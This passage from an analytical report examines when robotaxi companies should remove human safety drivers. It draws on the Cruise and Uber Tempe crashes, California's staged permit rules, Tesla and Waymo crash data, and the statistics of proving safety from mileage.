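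Cruise employees met state officials the next day. The Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video the employees showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it.

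On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It did not suspend Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November.

During 2024 the company resumed supervised driving in a few other cities. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

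A safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging. Even a driver whose attention had drifted, as critics of supervision worry it will, would have noticed hitting a pedestrian, and a person who has just hit someone would be very unlikely to drive on. The collision is weaker evidence for longer testing, because one car rarely throws a pedestrian under another, and Cruise could have tested with safety drivers for years without encountering this situation. A safety driver would have helped only by being in the car that night, which is an argument for keeping one permanently, or for rehearsing rare crashes in simulation and on closed tracks before removing the driver.

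Removing safety drivers early doesn't by itself explain the end of Cruise. Waymo received its authorisation on the same day, also ran without safety drivers, and kept its permits. The clearest difference between the two companies that autumn was Cruise's conduct after the collision. Regulators depended on Cruise to tell them what its car had done, which supports Koopman's demand for independent oversight and public crash data. The same demand would apply to a company that had tested for ten years.

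### Removing the driver in stages

In practice, companies and regulators mostly choose a course between the two extremes. A company takes the safety drivers out of a few cars in a limited area, watches the results, and then adds cars, roads and operating hours.

A small first stage exposes the public to little risk, even if the company has misjudged how safe its car is. Ten driverless cars each covering 100 miles a day would drive 90,000 miles in three months. At the human rate of one death per 100 million miles, the chance of a death would be about one in 1,100. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would still be less than one in 100. The larger danger is that the fleet then grows too quickly, so regulators have reason to watch the expansion from ten cars to a thousand at least as closely as the initial removal of drivers.

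Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for an ordinary car, 10,000 for a low-speed vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy truck (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

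The miles must cover the operating conditions in which the company wants to run its cars. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires an applicant for driverless testing to report crashes, hard braking and the system failures that affected its driving. To deploy the cars, the company must describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The department may ask outside experts to review the safety case.

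Members of the public may ride in test cars under these rules, but only if they pay nothing. To charge fares, a company also needs the CPUC's approval. In a letter about Waymo's service, CPUC (2026) explains that it has separate requirements for paid rides with and without a safety driver, and that a company must get the DMV's deployment permit before it can be approved for paid driverless rides.

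A company doesn't finish with supervised driving once it has a driverless testing permit. It must apply again before it changes any of seven things:

- the level of automation
- the types of road
- the top speed, if it rises by more than 15 miles per hour
- the area
- the days or hours of operation
- any restriction on the permit
- the make or model of vehicle

For an ordinary car, each application requires at least 25,000 miles with a safety driver. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with a deployment permit may drive the 25,000 miles for an amendment with or without a safety driver, and it must update its safety case. Software updates are not among the seven changes listed for driverless testing. This is a significant gap if Koopman is right that any update can make past crash data a poor guide to how the car will drive.

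The department can also reverse a stage. If something goes wrong during testing, it can reduce the fleet, the area or the hours, or require a person back in the car under certain conditions. It lifts the restriction when the company shows that it has fixed the problem. This gives a regulator an option between ignoring a fault and suspending the company, and it should make removing the driver early less risky, provided the regulator learns about the fault.

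People on both sides can object to California's test mileages. Sidley notes that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, but researchers have estimated that using deaths and injuries to show that a car is safe would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The two testing stages for an ordinary car total 100,000 miles, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the same total. Human drivers would have about one death in a thousand such programmes, so a car several times as deadly would nearly always complete one without killing anyone.

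The required mileages expose common faults better than rare ones. If a car makes a certain mistake once every 5,000 miles, its safety driver should see it about ten times in 50,000 miles. A mistake that occurs once in a million miles has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in that distance. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would complete a stage in 50 days, so the required driving need not delay a company for long. Someone who blames California's rules for lost lives would have to show that the paperwork and the department's reviews take much longer than the driving.

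Motional itself chose to remove its human drivers in stages when it returned to Las Vegas. It first offered rides there on Uber's app in December 2022, according to Motional (2022). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company later worked on improving its technology before attempting another commercial service, and moved towards software that relies more on neural networks. It relaunched on 13 March 2026 with a person behind the wheel to monitor the road, whom Motional calls a vehicle operator. It removed the operators less than nine months later, on 2 December, and kept the cars to a few busy parts of the city. Passengers can still reach human support, which The Straits Times says Motional's own employees provide from Las Vegas.

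When the companies relaunched the service, they already had a target for removing the operators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Hyundai-Backed Motional Relaunch Robotaxi Service in Vegas* (2026). They had no results yet from the new supervised rides with the public, and Koopman worries about this kind of milestone. A target can slip, and Motional may have been ready to miss it. But its staging would be more convincing as a safety measure if it had named in advance the results that would have kept the operators in their seats.

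### Cities that want a say over pace and numbers

California cities have little formal power over these stages. A company that wants to test without safety drivers must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates, hours and number of cars, but doesn't need their agreement. San Francisco's two transport agencies challenged the CPUC's rules for paid rides in December 2020. The commission refused them a rehearing the following May in its *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* (2021).

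London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants more power before driverless taxis arrive. He has called for a cap on their number and warned against "a big bang without proper regulation in place", Eastern Eye reported. He is concerned about congestion, air quality, and the livelihoods of taxi and private hire drivers. He also argues that London, with its narrow roads and almost 10 million people, differs from San Francisco.

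Uber's supervised trips in Wayve cars run under a licence from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Under the national framework for fully driverless cars, the authority can give or refuse consent for a service but can't license or manage it. Removing the safety driver therefore takes away some of the city's control. The power to refuse is still considerable, and a city could perhaps use it to bargain, but it is a clumsy tool if, for example, a company has 2,000 cars and the city would prefer 500.

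Khan's reasons have little to do with how long testing should last, since a robotaxi takes up the same road space with or without someone at the wheel. But a company that no longer pays safety drivers can afford many more cars, so a city that wants to cap the number of cars has reason to decide on the cap before the company removes the drivers.

Freenow by Lyft, which hopes to run driverless Baidu cars in London, replies that the national framework was an important reason for its investment. Danny O'Gorman, its general manager for the UK and Ireland, says the black-cab trade has other problems, since two-thirds of its drivers are over 50 and the vehicles are expensive. He expects new work in remote operations and servicing, but concedes that it is still unclear how regulators will oversee the services once they are running.

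Supporters of faster removal would add that if driverless cars are safer than human-driven taxis, a cap leaves some passengers in the more dangerous vehicle. This is a good argument when the passenger would otherwise take a minicab, but it fails for the many Londoners who would otherwise take the Tube or a bus. A robotaxi would probably make their journey more dangerous and add a car to the road.

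## Whether a human supervisor makes the car safer

How long a company should keep its safety drivers depends partly on how many crashes they prevent. If they catch nearly every mistake the software makes, a company that removes them may find that its cars crash much more often than they did in supervised testing. If they catch very few, another year of supervised testing is expensive and protects hardly anyone.

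Human supervisors differ in their training, oversight and controls, so evidence about one kind may not apply to another, though people often use it that way. A trained safety driver has a steering wheel and pedals, and an employer who can watch her work. A customer who buys a Level 2 car has the same controls but usually no training and no boss. Tesla has also used safety monitors, employees who ride in the front passenger seat of its robotaxis, where they have no wheel or pedals. Evidence that customers doze off doesn't show that trained employees will, and a safety driver's success doesn't show what someone could do from the passenger seat.

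### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem as it arises in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. The operator therefore gets the hardest part of the job and no practice at it.

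Citing vigilance studies by Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She thought an automatic alarm should look for rare faults instead, though somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. More happens on a street than on such a display, so the half-hour limit may not apply to driving. But a safety driver is watching for the car's mistakes, and the car may pass a thousand cyclists safely before it misjudges one.

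People also stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time. Plant managers used to make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging artificial failures would keep operators alert but reduce their trust in the machine.

Taking over is hard too. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner when something goes wrong and he needs to be better than average. He also has to work out what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver who looks up from her phone may have only a second.

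Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Her reasoning is an argument against any car that regularly needs a person to rescue it within a second or two, but it doesn't support removing the person from such a car.

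Bainbridge's paper also does not establish how many faults a bored supervisor still catches, and it could be most of them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises treating the variability of human behaviour as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that this variability is indispensable and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. A safety driver may slow down because a man on the kerb looks drunk, even if no rule covers that situation.

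### When the supervisor is a customer

In 2013, Google had employees try an early self-driving prototype on long trips around the San Francisco Bay Area and found that they had trouble paying attention. *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020) reports that one driver, alone in the car, fell asleep for 27 minutes at 60 miles per hour on Highway 101. Google gave up on a Level 2 product and aimed for Level 4, also skipping Level 3, where a customer must take over on request.

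The trial is good evidence that people trust a capable car too much, but weaker evidence that no design could keep them alert. Leonard and colleagues point out that Google didn't try to develop an interface that would hold drivers' attention. They recommend cameras that track the driver's gaze, and they consider Cadillac's Super Cruise a successful use of them. But IIHS warned in July 2026 that the monotony of supervising Level 2 systems can lead to attention fatigue, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

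Google stopped relying on its customers to supervise the car, but it didn't conclude that supervision was useless. It kept using employees as supervisors, as Waymo still does in its freeway tests.

A Level 3 car spares the driver the boredom of constant watching but makes it harder to take back control. The car has to detect a problem early enough for someone who has been reading or answering email to look up, understand the road and act. Leonard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that at higher speeds the available sensors did not reach far enough to give ample warning. An Uber test car from 2018 had a long-range radar that reached 591 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A car covers that distance in less than six seconds at 70 miles per hour and in about 20 seconds at 20 miles per hour. This is why several companies planned to offer Level 3 first in traffic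 jams.

### The death in Tempe

An Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, with a trained safety driver at the wheel. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when a 49-year-old woman began pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road with no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

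| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassed her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
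| 1.2 | Recognised that she was in the car's path, and held off braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer left |

The software detected the woman in time but predicted her path wrongly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

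By the time the software detected the danger, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when that second began. If it still couldn't avoid the collision afterwards, it only slowed the car gradually, which in effect left emergency braking to the safety driver.

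The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and in the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Uber had trained her for three weeks and rewarded her for her performance, and she had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

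She could also take over quickly when prompted. Earlier in the trip, she had control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. At 45 miles per hour, the car would travel about 200 feet in three seconds and roughly another 75 under hard braking. It was about 350 feet from the point of impact when it first detected the pedestrian. A watchful driver would have had to recognise the danger without an alarm, but she could have taken three seconds to respond and still stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

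The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's impaired crossing. A camera in the car filmed the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed such footage. The company had also recently removed the second employee from its test cars, after a tablet made it simpler to record events. This gave the remaining operator more to do and left no colleague in the car to notice that she was watching television.

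The Tempe crash is better evidence for supervising safety drivers than for removing them sooner. Advocates of removing them can fairly cite it as proof that even a trained driver may not be watching, but the same car with an empty seat would also have hit the woman. Uber afterwards put a second operator back in each car and began to monitor the operators' attention in real time.

Uber could also have relied less on a person. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, varying the pedestrian's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line, and Volvo had an interest in the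 result. Even so, this ordinary safety feature would probably have done better that night than the human supervisor did.

### What a supervised record hides

A car's record with a supervisor on board is hard to interpret. For example, suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 miles and its supervisor catches 90 percent of these mistakes. A mistake she misses counts as a failure, so the car fails once in a million miles. As the car improves, she has less to do and catches a smaller share of its mistakes.

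| Car | Makes a mistake once in | Supervisor catches | Fails once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 miles | 90% | 1 million miles |
| Twice as good | 200,000 miles | 50% | 400,000 miles |
| Ten times as good | 1 million miles | 50% | 2 million miles |

The original car's supervised record makes it look safer than it is. Anyone who saw one failure in a million miles and removed the supervisor would then see ten over the same distance. The improvement is also hard for outsiders to see, because a car that fails a tenth as often on its own has only half as many failures on its supervised record.

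But the best car's supervisor still halves its failures, even though she misses half its mistakes. Without her, the car would fail once every million miles, as often as the original car did with an alert supervisor. Her poor attention limits how much she helps, but it isn't by itself a reason to remove her.

In this example, complacency does the most damage when the car is twice as good as the original. That car makes half as many mistakes but fails two and a half times as often, because its supervisor has relaxed too early. The share of mistakes she catches is invented, and a real supervisor might stay alert for much longer. But if attention falls this quickly, the most dangerous stage of testing is when the car is good enough to trust but not good enough to run alone. A company would then need to watch its safety drivers more closely as its cars improved.

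Supervisors can also cause crashes. One of Uber's operators took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered his lane, and hit a parked car, though he may well have avoided a worse crash. A supervisor makes the car safer as long as she prevents more crashes than she causes. With the best car in the table, she prevents one failure every two million miles, so the car would be safer without her only if she caused comparable crashes more often than that. This could happen with a very good car, because she would have fewer failures to prevent but might make as many mistakes of her own as before.

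### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

Tesla has run its robotaxis both with and without human monitors, so its record looks like a natural test of whether the monitors make the cars safer. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explained that moving the human from the driver's seat to the passenger seat put the system in a higher category of automation, which brought new crash-reporting duties.

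The cars had a fairly steady crash rate with monitors on board. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counted nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reported 14 by February, and Fortune (2026) estimated that the fleet had passed 800,000 miles by mid-January. Together, these figures give about one crash every 57,000 miles. Electrek (2026) argued that the software alone must have a worse rate, since the monitors were presumably preventing other crashes. That is likely, though nobody outside Tesla knows how many they prevented.

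Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In March, only one car at a time ran without a monitor, in a small part of Austin, according to Electrek. Dallas and Houston followed in April, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, as The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* reported.

The only count that separates crashes with and without monitors comes from a critic of Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, used federal crash reports to count 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without. The cars without monitors had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September, or about 83,000 miles per crash. On the face of it, the cars became safer after the monitors left.

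The figures can't support that conclusion, because Tesla kept changing its software, chose where to remove the monitors, and kept the driverless cars on slow streets. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* found that the median speed before the 43 crashes was 1 mile per hour. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* put the highest at 29. Some crashes were plainly the other driver's fault, as when a pickup truck rear-ended a stopped Cybercab.

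The label "driverless" is also imprecise here. One of the four Cybercab crashes that AutoGuide lists under the driverless service happened with a monitor on board. By Motorhead's count, an employee was driving the car remotely in three crashes after 22 January. In two earlier crashes, a remote operator was driving while a monitor was in the car. In one of those, the monitor had asked for help, and the remote operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

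Motorhead also claims that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles, citing an increase in driverless crashes from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. Tesla's mileage figures suggest the opposite. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's total mileage to that point. There had been nine crashes by the end of that month, or about one every 42,000 miles, so "zero notable incidents" evidently did not mean zero crashes. Over the next two months, the cars drove roughly another 1.6 million miles and had 15 crashes, or about one every 100,000 miles. The crash counts are small, and the mileage figures come from Tesla.

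Tesla claimed in its October safety report that its cars had driven 3.1 million driverless miles without an injury, including 862,000 at night and 113,000 in the rain. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over the same distance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. But Motorhead found that a driverless crash had put someone in hospital by September. Both accounts can be right only if they count injuries differently. Tesla's mileage total also excludes all miles driven with a monitor or in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla still keeps a safety driver in each car there because it doesn't want to share its data with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*.

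Even complete data on the Texas fleet would not show whether a safety driver at the wheel helps, because the people Tesla removed had no steering wheel. Four Cybercabs with steering wheels and test drivers crashed in September, and two of those crashes injured someone. These crashes don't settle the question either, because Tesla uses these cars for harder driving, including on highways, where one hit a passenger car at 53 miles per hour.

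IIHS found that 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police happened in driverless operation, and the other 25 happened under supervision. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive with a supervisor, so nobody outside Waymo can say whether its cars had more of these crashes per mile with a supervisor or without one.

A company could test directly whether monitors make its cars safer by assigning them at random to cars with the same software on the same streets, but the test would take a long time. At Tesla's recent rate, cars without monitors would crash about ten times in a million miles. If monitors prevented half of those crashes, cars with monitors would crash about five times over the same distance, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that small.

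### What supervised miles can reveal

Crashes are a poor measure of how well a supervised car drives, because the supervisor's job is to prevent them. Her takeovers are more informative. In a million miles, the original car in the illustration makes ten mistakes, which lead to nine takeovers and one failure, so counting only failures would miss nine of the ten mistakes.

Not every takeover prevents a crash. Uber's operators could mark each one on a tablet as "Critical", for a potential hazard, or "Autonomy", for odd but harmless behaviour. A nervous safety driver may step in when the software was about to brake anyway. To find out whether a takeover prevented a crash, engineers can load the recorded scene into a simulator, remove the human's action and let the software continue. They can then vary how fast the pedestrian walks or how hard the car ahead brakes, and see how often the car hits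 something. Volvo varied the pedestrian's movements like this after the Tempe crash.

The answer's accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. In reality, a pedestrian might jump back or a driver might swerve into another lane. Engineers who assume everyone else carries on as before will probably count some crashes that would never have happened and miss others.

Inattention distorts the number of takeovers as well. The supervisor takes over nine times every million miles in the original car, but only once every two million miles in the car that is ten times as good. A company that tracked only takeovers would conclude that its car had become 18 times as good, and one that tracked only failures would conclude that it had become twice as good. Adding takeovers and failures gives the true figure of ten, as long as the company also finds the mistakes that nobody noticed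 and that happened to hurt no one.

Fewer takeovers can mean either that the car is improving or that the safety driver has stopped watching. In the 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the safety driver did not take over once. Uber could have learned why only by reviewing footage from the camera pointed at her. A company that wants to use its takeover record as evidence for removing safety drivers should also publish how much of the time those drivers had their eyes on the road.

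## What "judged safe" means and who judges

Even when a company's takeover record can be trusted, somebody has to decide how good it must be before the human driver is removed. People who want the driver removed "as soon as the car is judged safe" rarely say what kind of human driver the car must be safer than, how certain that judgment must be, or whether a company may judge its own car.

### Safer than which driver

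Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar streets in the same cities, because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are now. On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A car that only matched San Francisco's drivers would have nearly four times as many of these crashes per mile as Phoenix's drivers. The difference may come from the cities' streets rather than their drivers. Because rates vary this much between cities, Waymo advises against using a national average.

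Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages that don't separate night from day. This matters because crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Koopman objected that the average-driver benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined the effect of old cars by comparing injury claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of these newer cars, only slightly less than its 92 percent advantage over drivers in general. This mostly answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers, because they can own new cars too.

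Waymo uses a stricter comparison when it assesses how well its software avoids collisions before release. It compares the software with a hypothetical driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Engineers can do this in a simulator, but regulators can't look up a crash rate for such a driver in road statistics, because people are only sometimes in that state and nobody records how many miles they drive in it.

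### How many miles without a death

Suppose that a fleet has R deaths per mile on average and that each happens independently of the others. Over n miles it should have about Rn deaths, and the chance that it has none is e^(−Rn). This chance shrinks as the miles add up, so a long clean record becomes hard to explain as luck. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R, the chance of a lucky clean record can be no more than 1 − C. At the minimum distance the two are equal:

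e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/R

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing by the death rate gives 275 million miles. (They write the formula in terms of the chance of completing a mile without a failure, but the answer is the same.)

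The required confidence level matters as much as which human driver the vehicle is compared with. Kalra and Paddock note that 95 and 99 percent are common standards, while the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent for vehicle components.

| Confidence | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64 million |
| 75% | 127 million |
| 95% | 275 million |
| 99% | 422 million |

A regulator who accepted 50 percent confidence instead of 95 percent would need less than a quarter of the miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time instead of one time in twenty. The 95 percent is how often such a fleet would fail the test. It is not the chance that a fleet that passes is safer than human drivers.

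The human fatality rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. In the United States, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022. Human driving had become more dangerous since 2013, so using the 2022 rate would cut the distance needed to show that autonomous cars are no worse from 275 million miles to about 224 million.

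### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of these cars, that mileage would have been enough to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was below the 2022 rate, but not quite enough to show that it was below the lower 2013 rate.

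But two people had died in crashes involving Waymos. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's account, lists a January 2025 pile-up in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo, and a September 2025 collision in Tempe in which a motorcyclist struck a Waymo and a second vehicle then hit him. A third person died in August 2026, after the mileage count ended. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a driver in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he came into contact with a Waymo.

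The simple formula uses the chance of having no deaths, so it no longer applies after one occurs. The same reasoning still works if it uses the chance of having at most the number of deaths observed. At the 2013 death rate, the miles needed for 95 percent confidence rise quickly as the number of deaths increases.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
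| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's cars had two deaths in 271 million miles. With that many deaths, they needed to drive more than twice as far to show statistically that they had a lower death rate than human drivers. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and two or fewer about 43 percent of the time. Waymo's record on deaths is therefore compatible with its cars being much safer than human drivers or no safer. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

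Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), so its supporters might argue that these deaths shouldn't count. Excluding them would be reasonable if the human benchmark also excluded the many drivers in fatal crashes who weren't at fault. If that halved the human rate, Waymo would need 550 million miles without a death that was its fault, and it would still be only about halfway to that total.

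The benchmark is also unfair to Waymo because the national rate counts each death once, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A fairer comparison is the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes, which is higher because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles. The gap is large for crashes in general. Waymo gives 2022 national figures of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

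### Why a small improvement is so hard to prove

So far the test has been whether the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet that was 20 percent safer would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. Chance alone can easily move the second number by six or seven, so the fleet would pass this test only half the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, it would have to drive more than 11 billion miles.

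The distance needed to confirm that a car is safer than people grows much faster than the improvement shrinks. For a car 5 percent safer, Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion miles, which they called "almost ludicrous". By the same formula, a car 10 percent safer would need about 51 billion. Confirming from deaths that a car met the 10 percent rule in RAND's model of early release would therefore have required about 200 times the distance Waymo has driven.

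Large improvements are much easier to show. A fleet 75 percent safer than people would average about 1.6 deaths in 578 million miles. It would have about a four in five chance of two or fewer deaths, which would be enough to show that it was safer than people. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, and Waymo now has 4,000. A fleet that had already driven as many miles as Waymo's, and was adding five million a week, would reach 578 million in a little over a year.

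Injuries provide evidence sooner because they are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20 percent improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes, and Waymo has driven further than both. But a regulator who infers deaths from injuries has to assume that deaths fall when injuries do. They might not if the software handled ordinary traffic very well but occasionally failed to see someone when driving at high speed.

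Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo says that separating the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown greatly. These are fair reasons to use an average, but the software on the road today has a much shorter record than 271 million miles, and each major update shortens it again.

### Evidence before the driver gets out

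A company about to remove its first safety driver has no driverless miles. Its supervised miles provide some evidence, despite the difficulties already described, but for rare dangers it has to rely mostly on simulation, staged tests and an argument that ties the evidence together.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The study is good evidence that the software doesn't make the mistakes that kill people in Chandler. It can't reveal mistakes that only software makes, because no human driver ever had those crashes. Uber's car in Tempe discarded its record of a pedestrian's earlier movement each time it reclassified her, and a collection of human crashes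 wouldn't have prompted anyone to test for that.

Simulators can also make rare dangers common. Suppose simulated drivers cut in front of the car 1,000 times as often as real drivers do. The car then encounters as many cut-ins in a thousand simulated miles as it would in a million real ones, so engineers count each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations more often, and reported in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that this sped up testing by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. The method depends on knowing how often real drivers create these situations. If cutting in is ten times as common as the engineers believe, they will underestimate the crashes it causes by a factor of ten. The result will also leave out any danger they didn't think to simulate.

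Scenario tests put a real or simulated car through set situations, such as a cyclist swerving out or a car running a red light. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposed that an outside body run two tests: a "driver licensing test" of set scenarios, and a test in realistic traffic to estimate how often the car crashes. The researchers tried both on Autoware, a free driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as a human driver. The tests can therefore identify a poor system, but a pass would give a regulator weaker evidence, because developers can tune a car to scenarios they know in advance. The scenarios may also leave out rare events. Few people would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle, as happened with a Cruise car.

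The safety case brings this evidence together. Its main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe without a driver in downtown Las Vegas. Engineers divide that claim into smaller ones and support each with track tests, simulations and supervised driving, which makes gaps easier to see. One smaller claim might be that the car stops for people who cross outside a crosswalk at night. Anyone who had asked Uber for its evidence on this in 2018 would have learned that its engineers hadn't designed the car to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

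UL 4600, the standard that Koopman led, sets out what such a document should contain. UL, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020. It lists many hazards for the company to address or give a reason for dismissing. It also calls for an independent assessment and for the company to keep checking its assumptions after the cars are on the road. If the company argues that the car almost never loses sight of a pedestrian, for instance, it should measure how often that happens. But UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so a company can follow it faithfully and still choose a weak definition of "acceptably safe".

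Waymo's engineers decide whether to release each new version of the software by checking it against a set of approval criteria. Waymo justifies those criteria separately, in its safety case. It later uses crash statistics to check both the release decision and the safety case, but says explicitly that it doesn't use them to decide whether the cars are safe enough.

People who write a safety case usually want to reach its conclusion, which can bias their work. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found the Nimrod's safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". The firm hired as an independent adviser hadn't caught the errors either. An operator whose investors are waiting for a driverless launch has at least as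 strong a reason to believe its own argument, so it matters who reviews the safety case and whether they can reject it.

### How safe the public wants the cars to be

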